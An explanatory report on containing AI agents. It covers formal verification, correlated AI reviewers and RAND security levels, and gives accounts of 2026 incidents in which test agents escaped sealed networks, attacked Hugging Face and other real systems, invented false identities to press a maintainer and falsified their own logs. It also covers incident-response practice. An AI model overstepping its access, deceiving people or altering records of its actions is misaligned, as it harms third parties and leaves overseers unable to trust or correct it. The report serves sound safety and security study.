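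Testing checks a program on some inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program has a certain property for every possible input. Gekker and colleagues would like engineers to prove, for example, that an agent cannot send more than a set amount of data to outside networks.

In a simple version of the proof, let L be the daily limit, c the amount sent so far today and s the size of the next packet. The program sends the packet only if c + s ≤ L, then adds s to c. At midnight c is 0, which is within the limit. Sending a packet keeps c within the limit, and refusing one leaves c unchanged. So c can never exceed L, whatever packets the agent tries to send.

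The proof assumes that all data leaves through this program, that the agent cannot reset c or change the clock, and that the hardware behaves as its designers described. It also covers only the property that engineers wrote down. They can define "no more than one gigabyte a day" exactly, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful action. Gekker and colleagues accept that formal verification cannot remove every risk, but argue that securing the parts people can define would still leave an agent far fewer weaknesses to exploit.

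Proofs of this kind used to take so much expert labour that few companies attempted them. AI coding agents may greatly reduce that labour. The developer does not have to trust the agent that writes a proof, because a small separate program can check each step. People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes and decide whether it is the one they need.

### Why two similar reviewers are weaker than they look

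Banks and armies often require two people to approve a dangerous action. The rule works because two people have different knowledge and seldom make the same mistake. Gekker and colleagues warn that approval by two AI agents gives weaker protection, since models with similar training data are likely to miss the same problems and may be fooled by the same trick.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of these actions (0.10 × 0.10). Now suppose 30% of each reviewer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a kind of code that neither understands. Both reviewers therefore miss the same 3% of harmful actions. Each misses another 7% for unrelated reasons, and those misses coincide in about 0.5% of cases (0.07 × 0.07). In total, about 3.5% of harmful actions get past both reviewers, or 35 in every 1,000 instead of 10.

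Adding a third reviewer with the same blind spot lowers the miss rate only to about 3.03%, whereas three independent reviewers would miss 0.1%. Adding more reviewers like these cannot bring it below 3%. The calculation also treats harmful actions as random. An agent that had found the shared blind spot could use it every time, and the second approval would then add no protection.

The 30% is an assumption, but there is good evidence that AI models make similar mistakes:

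- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models resemble each other more in their errors, even after allowing for the agreement that high accuracy alone would produce.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI models that judge other models' answers. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.
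- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of this would appear among good human forecasters too, because everyone who gives an event a 5% chance is wrong together when it happens.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human raters may explain some of them.

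These studies cover forecasts, preferences and grading. They do not measure how often two models would approve the same harmful action, so they support the direction of the calculated result but not the specific numbers.

Buying AI reviewers from two companies probably gives much less protection than buying encryption devices from two manufacturers. Thiergart and colleagues require two such devices, from different manufacturers, on each link between sites so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The American agencies' advice to use models from different families is still sensible, but Gekker and colleagues prefer human review, hardware limits and formal verification as the main safeguards. Because people tire, human review is best saved for the few actions that hardware and proofs cannot cover.

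### RAND's five security levels

To help developers judge how much of this protection is enough, RAND proposed five security levels in 2024, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts about how feasible each way of stealing model weights was for five classes of attacker. It then generally placed each security measure at the lowest level where the matching attack became realistic.

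| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, least privilege |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
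| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The experts agreed closely about the first two levels and much less about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements with little public evidence behind them.

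RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later called for a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, began work in March 2025 and published Thiergart and colleagues' draft a year later. The group wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

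SL5 is so far a set of plans, which concentrate on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. Several basic questions remain open, including whether suitable chips will arrive in time and whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

Sources disagree even about how secure AI companies are now. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter by attacksurfaceai, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, though it also reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April through a contractor's access. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Gekker and colleagues, auditors still lack practical ways to check whether a company complies with standards like RAND's.

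### Which measures also contain a model

RAND wrote its security levels to prevent the theft or copying of weights, so the AI system is the asset to protect. When the system itself is the threat, some of the measures work just as well, but others are designed to protect the system rather than contain it.

| Measure | Against a thief | Against a model already inside |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, double doors and staff vetting | Keep intruders and some dishonest applicants out | Do little, except make human accomplices harder to find |
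| Shielding against stray radio signals | Stops eavesdropping from outside | Does little unless the agent can send signals by radio |
| Confidential computing | Hides the weights from people who control the machine | Does not limit the actions that follow from the model's outputs |
| A cap on outgoing data | Makes copying the weights very slow | Makes self-copying equally slow, but lets short commands through |
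| Signed software only | Blocks a thief's programs | Blocks unapproved programs that the agent writes |
| Narrow permissions and protected logs | Limit and record the use of a stolen account | Limit and record what the agent does |

Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat and say that defences against them overlap substantially with defences against states. Their draft does not yet include measures specific to misaligned models. According to the Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the task force also hopes to contain loss of control long enough to develop technical solutions to alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

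The overlap doesn't cover harm that stays inside the developer's own systems. If the research agent put a subtle flaw into the training code for the next model, no weights would leave those systems and no alarm at the boundary would go off. The overlap also doesn't cover harm done through permitted channels, such as the invoice agent's payment. A developer at SL5 could therefore still have a control incident, and a company at SL2 might prevent many such incidents with careful permissions.

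Measures against theft can make it harder to detect and respond to an AI system that acts outside its instructions. Confidential computing hides what happens inside the protected area, and Gekker and colleagues note that companies lack monitoring tools that work there and are unsure how to respond to an incident they cannot inspect. A developer's own agents may need less secrecy. Gekker and colleagues point out that a company using its models internally can often inspect traffic that a cloud provider would have to leave private.

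### Is ordinary engineering enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They think people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs, according to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Another summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists their proposed methods, including auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, least privilege and formal verification. According to that summary, they also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power and consider "superintelligence" incoherent once the two are separated.

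Engineering practice gives a good deal of support to the view that an AI agent's access matters as well as its intelligence, and that people decide how much access to grant. Keeping a bank password away from an agent that processes invoices requires no breakthrough. A cap on outgoing data sets the same limit for a highly capable agent as for a weak one.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the writer oliviahelens, calls the claim that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". Security specialists provide firmer evidence that breakthroughs are needed. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The same defences would presumably fail against an AI agent as skilled as such a state's hackers. Thiergart and colleagues also say that fully dealing with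 malicious inputs will take research breakthroughs.

The comparison with a state is imperfect because a state has spies, factories and decades of preparation, while an AI agent has an insider's access and can run as thousands of copies.

As AI becomes more capable, some safeguards would fail sooner than others. Those that rely on a reviewer's understanding weaken first, because a reviewer who cannot follow the agent's code cannot judge whether it is safe. Missing network connections, expired credentials and hardware limits should last longer, though a capable agent might find a flaw in their implementation or persuade an employee to carry a disk out of the building. Better AI may also help the defenders, for example by writing proofs that were once too expensive to produce.

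Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the many agents that do limited work with limited access, and familiar measures are the right place to start for any agent. Their conclusion looks much weaker for an agent that can outwit its reviewers and has broad permissions and an internet connection. Developers have some control over when they reach that point. If the research agent works in a sealed network with access to one folder, instead of holding credentials for the whole company, its guards can be less capable, but it will get less research done.

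## What happened in 2026, and how strong is the evidence for the threat?

In 2026 AI agents broke into or interfered with other people's computer systems several times, mostly while developers and testers were measuring how well the agents could hack. These incidents are strong evidence that the organisations running the tests were not ready for the agents they were testing. They are much weaker evidence that an AI system could escape human control permanently, because staff who tried to shut the agents down succeeded.

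### Warnings that went nowhere

The largest incident involved OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had left some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. Instead, the agents set up a shared message board on an internal service, got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems that Hugging Face's customers rely on. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

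OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent this. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over the internal service with administrator rights. The responders took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

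OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not see the significance of agents communicating with one another. The outage probably looked to a security engineer like a damaged server with a flaw to patch, while someone who studies model behaviour might have worried more that agents with separate tasks were cooperating. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. Hindsight is a reasonable excuse for May, but it is a poor one for 27 June because responders had already identified the message board by then.

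OpenAI also did not run its monitoring software on these tests. The software reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, and it already covered many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

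When an alert on 19 July finally led to a full investigation, OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had since identified. The second threat-modelling assumption to fail, after the sealed network, was that a developer knows where all its models are running.

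Most of what is known about OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI. Two staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out an outside investigation of what the agents did, but it did not cover OpenAI's response. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. There were over 70,000 messages and files, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

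### A contractor and its customers

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. All the incidents happened in or through a test environment belonging to Irregular, the company that led the *AI Security Priorities* agenda with RAND.

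Claude's task was to find secret information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told it that the network was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the network was connected to the internet, and Claude attacked real systems that it mostly thought were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, it reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. In another, it published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the public registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour.

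Neither company had made sure that the other had checked the connection. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have tested the environment beforehand, watched the logs during the runs and read more of them afterwards. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers. It also says that it had thousands of simulations to run when the mistake happened, with results usually due within 48 to 72 hours. Irregular's engineers had chosen a name for the fictional company without noticing that it matched a real web domain.

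Irregular argues that the attacks were hard to spot in the logs. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, and a hacking test is full of activity that would look suspicious anywhere else. This explains why reading the logs did not reveal the problem sooner, but not why nobody tested whether a supposedly offline machine could reach the internet. That test requires no judgement about what the agent is doing.

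Meta and Google also had cases that involved Irregular. The contractor does not name its customers, but it says the disclosures after Anthropic's concern the same underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. It traces that issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three, so the two accounts do not quite match. Either way, one contractor's mistake can appear in the news as several developers' failures. A tally of roughly thirty cases therefore overstates the number of independent failures, and it may also understate how far a single mistake can spread when competing developers hire the same tester.

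Anthropic's first search missed an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in August the company found this fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic says its wider scan found nothing else of similar or worse severity, and that the same contractor built all four tests.

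### A government tester's open connection

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. It also had the developers' filters against hacking switched off to see what the models could do without them. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

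In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to an open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not a reliable comparison of the two models. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

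AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Detection depended on general network monitoring because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough, so its threat model was out of date. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the task. That mistake cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because they also overstepped in runs where the instructions were sound.

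### Late detection and late notice

The table compares the incidents by what the organisations did. The times run from the harmful activity, not from the first warning sign.

| Incident | Who ran the agents | Organisational safeguard that failed | Who noticed | Time to detection and notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | Staff did not escalate earlier warnings, and the reasoning monitor did not cover the test | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents entered production systems. It told Hugging Face the next day. |
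| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic, using Irregular's environment | No adequate check that the environment was offline | Anthropic | At least 12 weeks for the earliest. Anthropic began contacting the organisations three days after identifying the incidents. |
| Other organisations' systems, January | Anthropic, using a test Irregular built | The same missing check | Anthropic | At least six months |
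| People and projects on GitHub, 25–28 July | AISI | No monitor designed for the test, and an old judgement about internet access | AISI's security team | Up to three days. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report. |

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. According to a timeline summarised by the blogger Philipp Dubach, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's decisive alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it.

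OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July the two companies found that they had been separately investigating the same stolen credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's public admission came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. In the meantime, Hugging Face had been treating a competence test as a crime by unknown people.

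The organisations that Claude attacked had even less warning. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic acted fairly promptly once it knew, so nearly all of the delay was in detection. Australia's government did not learn of an 18 June incident involving its Medicare portal until 10 September, 84 days later.

Telling a victim late about a break-in adds to the damage. Until the victim knows, it cannot replace stolen passwords or tell its customers, and the logs it needs for an investigation may be gone by the time it hears. The organisation that ran the agent usually has the fullest record of what happened, so the victim also depends on the party that harmed it for most of the evidence.

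### What controlled studies have found

The incidents show what a few agents did in unusual circumstances. Researchers have also run controlled studies of the abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers 19 of these studies and calls the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

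The reviewers took eight properties from published threat models and asked three questions about each study:

- Does it measure the property it claims to measure? A model that appears to deceive may be repeating a pattern from stories in its training data.
- Does it cover the whole property? A test of whether a model can copy a file covers only a small part of surviving on other people's computers.
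- Would the result hold outside the experiment?

Three reviewers independently rated each point as reasonable, a reason for caution or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote. Any insufficient rating made a study "speculative". Otherwise, its finding was classed as plausible or implausible depending on which way the result pointed, "highly" so if most ratings were reasonable and "weakly" so if most were reasons for caution.

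Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Two studies agreed on reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend. The other four were agency, persuasion, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a different goal in training from the one its developers intended. The evidence on autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running, was speculative because the two available studies conflicted.

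Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, came out as weakly implausible. Stricter scoring would make it highly implausible, and more generous scoring could make it weakly plausible.

No study did well on the third question, whether its result would hold outside the experiment. The reviewers suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever could, because a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape would itself be dangerous. They also say their sample would tend to make the evidence look stronger than it is, because studies with striking results attract more attention. On the other hand, they looked only at models available up to mid-2025, which are now badly out of date. The review also does not cover people gradually handing over control, or assess how the eight properties might work together.

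The 2026 incidents supply some of the missing evidence. The review found no confirmation that reward hacking would arise in natural conditions, but OpenAI now names it as a primary driver of a break-in at a real company. AISI's agent invented false identities without anyone telling it to deceive. These cases had real victims, but without control groups they don't show how often such behaviour occurs or what causes it. They add no evidence of autonomous replication at Anthropic, which says that Claude did not copy itself out of any of the test environments.

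The incidents also complicate the idea that situational awareness makes a model dangerous. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing its software package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. A model that understood its situation better might have stopped, as a newer Anthropic model did once it identified its target as real.

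The Singapore Consensus also treats the evidence as covering parts of the problem. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities and behaviour that undermine control as early warnings of loss of control, and as already a major practical difficulty for safety testing. An agent that hides what it is doing would still need several other things for a loss of control, including somewhere to run that its operators could not reach. Bengio and colleagues add that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, which fits what happened at Irregular and much of what happened at OpenAI.

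### Is full loss of control a realistic threat?

Sceptics can argue that these agents did roughly what their testers had asked, using openings that people had left. The testers instructed them to attack computers and, in Anthropic's case, also told them that nothing they met was real. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

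Ordinary defences also worked, if late. Hugging Face removed the agents, a maintainer rejected the harmful code, and AISI ended its runs within an hour. None of these incidents looks like a case of AI that people can no longer stop. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern, though it accepted that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

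The sceptics' account fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. OpenAI had intended its agents to be offline, and they defeated working controls to get out. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and probably unauthorised, then carried on. One hesitated until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, so the behaviour was not inevitable, but several hundred joined in.

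Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test would be scored. People who are alarmed can point out that this trivial aim was enough to produce a coordinated attack lasting several days. The agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsified passages. If agents can falsify their records, an operator may not be able to rely on the logs that would reveal a more serious problem.

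The incidents also happened to OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI, which employ people who study this danger and should have been among the hardest organisations to surprise. METR had documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. If specialists take weeks or months to notice what a test agent has done, an agent that was trying to hide would have a good deal of time to act before anyone noticed.

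By the definitions used in this field, all of these were control incidents and none was clearly a loss of control. The Hugging Face attack came closest. For eleven days, from 8 to 19 July, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know that it needed to. Its ability to stop them gave no protection while the harm was happening, but it still matters that this ability worked once OpenAI knew to use it. Full loss of control would require agents that keep going after their operators find out, and nobody has reported a case of that.

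Full loss of control is unproven but plausible enough to prepare for. The sceptics are right about what has happened so far, but their argument is weaker as a forecast because it depends on operators still having time to correct their mistakes, and the agents are improving quickly.

### What test runs can show about deployed products

A test run can show that a model is able to do something, but not how often a product will do it, because the product runs with different safeguards and tasks. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. The two organisations counted somewhat different things, but the gap is a good reason not to quote either figure as the risk from AI agents in general.

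Impossible tasks are one reason the tests were unrepresentative. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An agent that is working on an impossible task, has a large reasoning budget and rarely gives up will eventually try things that a customer's agent never would.

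There is some direct evidence about products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In that test, the tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. Both are developers' claims about their own products, and OpenAI was testing for a kind of misbehaviour it already knew to look for.

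Safeguards can make serious unsanctioned actions much rarer and still leave a problem at scale. Suppose that one agent task in 20,000 leads to such an action without safeguards, and that safeguards make this 100 times rarer. A service handling a million tasks a day would still have one serious case every two days on average. The real figure could be far lower, since few customers ask an agent to break into anything, but a test of a few hundred runs would be unlikely to detect a rate of one in two million.

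Product safeguards also don't protect against models that are never released as products. An internal research model was mainly responsible for what happened at Hugging Face, and developers often try out their most capable systems internally first, with fewer restrictions. The 2026 tests are fairly direct evidence about this kind of internal use, because they were a normal part of the developers' work.

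## What does it take to detect and respond to a loss of control?

In the 2026 incidents, operators generally took longer to notice that an agent had gone wrong than to stop it. Operators therefore need good alarms, but they also need to know who has the authority to stop the agents, whom to warn, and when it is safe to restart them. The main American guidance on these questions is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA intends the guidance mainly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

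### When the AI system is the source

Cybersecurity teams already have standard procedures for incidents, and the October practices build on NIST's general guide to them, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. But that guide is for attacks on computer systems, and early government work on AI incidents likewise treated the AI system as the thing to protect. SecurityWeek reports that when CISA ran an exercise with more than 50 AI experts at a Microsoft site in Virginia, it defined an incident as something that endangers an AI system, the systems connected with it or the information they hold.

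The October practices deal with the opposite case, though one event can be both. If the research agent breaks into another company, the break-in is a control incident for the developer and a cyberattack for the other company. The other company needs to close the route the agent used and find out what it has lost, while the developer needs to find out why the model did it and whether other copies would do the same.

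This difference explains why the agencies exclude an agent that an attacker has misled. If a hidden command on a web page caused the break-in, responders should look for the attacker and block the page. If the agent broke in without being told to, there is no attacker to find, and every copy of the model may have the same fault. The cause may be unclear at first, so responders should contain the agent before they classify the event.

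In a near-miss, the research agent might find an administrator's password and try it, but fail because the password expired the day before. Near-misses are worth recording because they reveal the same weaknesses as incidents without the harm. However, the definitions leave much to judgement. A company that wants a short list of incidents can decide that an action was not "significant" or that a risk was not "foreseeable".

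### The ten practices

Practices 1 and 2 cover preparation. According to the National Law Review's summary, operators should run agents on single-use machines and send internet traffic through a monitored gateway that reaches only listed sites. They should look for ways an agent could survive a shutdown, such as code that restarts it, and pay particular attention to copying of the weights and unmonitored use of the model. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

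Operators should also hold drills, decide in advance how to score an incident's severity, and give outsiders a way to report a problem. A company under attack may need that channel to reach the developer whose agent is responsible. Senior leaders should approve the risk before a run starts, though one assessment can cover many runs. That allowance seems risky, because AISI's trouble came partly from applying an old judgement about internet access to newer models. A new model should probably require a new assessment.

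Practices 3 and 4 cover detection. Operators should write down what each agent is allowed to do, then monitor the model's reasoning and outputs, the software that connects the model to its tools, the computer it runs on and the network. They can also plant "canaries", decoys such as a fake password that no legitimate task would use. Anything that touches one has probably left its permitted area. The agencies want operators to test their monitors by attacking them, because an agent could write something that misleads a monitor that is itself a language model.

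Practices 5 and 6 cover the response. Operators should automatically stop the affected agents, pause similar ones, cancel any credentials the agents obtained and rebuild the machines. They should also save the weights, the logs and a copy of the environment, including the actions that safeguards rejected, since these may show what the agent was trying to do. This is harder if the agent runs on a single-use machine, which may erase the evidence when the job ends, so the operator has to copy it first.

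Practice 7 covers recovery. Staff rebuild from verified copies, check that every monitor and shutdown mechanism works, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it. If the incident happened during training, the agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning the repair must not reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect. Suppose a developer penalises the research agent in training whenever the monitor flags it. The agent may stop misusing passwords, or it may learn to misuse them in ways the monitor does not flag, and the flags would stop in either case.

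Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting, which the agencies want operators to do throughout an incident. Operators should warn everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including companies it only passed through, and give their responders timelines and transcripts. After meeting any legal duty to report, they can voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to the NSA and to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). They should also inform the public where appropriate.

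It is too early to know whether these practices prevent failures, but they seem fairly well suited to those of 2026. Checking the gateway before a run would have revealed that Irregular's supposedly offline machines could reach the internet. At OpenAI, more monitoring would not have changed the decision to let the run continue after the June alert, but a rule that stops the run until somebody justifies continuing might have.

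### What the NIST workshop found missing

Response procedures written for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, according to MeriTalk's account of NIST Internal Report 8621. The report presents findings from NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants.

One gap is that ordinary monitoring, which records network traffic, logins and programs, may miss a change in a model's behaviour. Participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of what happens while the model decides what to do. These records can contain sensitive information, so an organisation has to weigh their value to a future investigation against the privacy of the people whose data the agent handled. ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may each control part of the evidence, and that participants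 wanted contracts in place before an incident to guarantee access to it.

Containment is another gap, because isolating one computer may not stop an agent. Participants proposed cancelling the agent's authorisation everywhere at once. That requires a list of its credentials, which many organisations don't have. Amazon Web Services (2026) said in slides for the workshop that the accounts and keys AI systems create never appear in the inventories responders use. Responders then cannot tell how far the damage reaches or which business function will stop if they cancel a key. If the research agent shares a key with the company's backup system, cancelling that key at night may contain the agent but also stop the backups.

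Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, says in its incident guide that conventional frameworks do not adequately deal with AI decisions that nobody can observe or behaviour that nobody can control, so an organisation may suspend far more than it needs to. The guide adds observability and controllability as criteria for judging an organisation's readiness.

The workshop also found a need for common reporting formats and consistent terms. The security executive who counted roughly thirty disclosed cases in TechRadar puts the number above 80 in his own tally of developers' reports and documented instances. Without an agreed definition of what counts as one incident, it is hard to say which number is right or whether incidents are becoming more common.

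NIST plans to update its general guide, with one part on cyberattacks involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. It has set no deadlines.

### Watching for warning signs

Intelligence services use a method called indications and warning. Analysts work out what a rival would have to do before attacking, such as moving fuel forward or cancelling soldiers' leave, then watch for those signs. No single sign proves much, but several together may justify an alert. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels apply this method to AI.

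*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), notes that researchers have identified deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs. A defender has to turn these into observable events. For the research agent, deception might mean that its progress report disagrees with the logs. Self-preservation might mean that it edits its shutdown script, and replication might mean that a second copy of the weights appears in a folder where no experiment needs it.

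It helps to combine signs because even a monitor that is rarely wrong can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000. Engineers get ten false alarms a day, or 300 a month. If there is one real incident a month and the monitor always catches it, only one alarm in 301 is real, and the engineers will soon expect every alarm to be false.

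Suppose a decoy password also produces a false alarm in one run out of 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both signs would then appear by accident in one run in a million, or about 0.3 times a month. If the real incident always produces both signs, an alarm that requires both is real about three times out of four. That alarm would miss an incident that produced only one sign, so a sensible operator might pause a single run after one sign but require both before pausing every agent.

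The method has a serious weakness here, because analysts have no past losses of control to learn from when deciding which signs matter. Somani and colleagues find no clear consensus on the best indicators. Most detection also depends on developers testing their models before release and monitoring them afterwards. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run and modify the model with little or no monitoring. A clear set of indicators is still better than none, but observing none of them is weak evidence of safety.

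### When an incident becomes an emergency

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria. Developers should write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider mandatory reporting, protect employees who disclose risks and help track computing resources. The October practices include a definition and recommend severity scores and drills. But they are a guide for the operator, and a public emergency needs a threshold that governments share.

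*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three severity classes for incidents, based on how much infrastructure people would have to restrict or shut down. It also distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, caused for example by many systems interacting too fast for people to follow.

| Class | Scale of the response | If the system is adversarial | If the cause is accidental |
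|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, checkpoints that need a person |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

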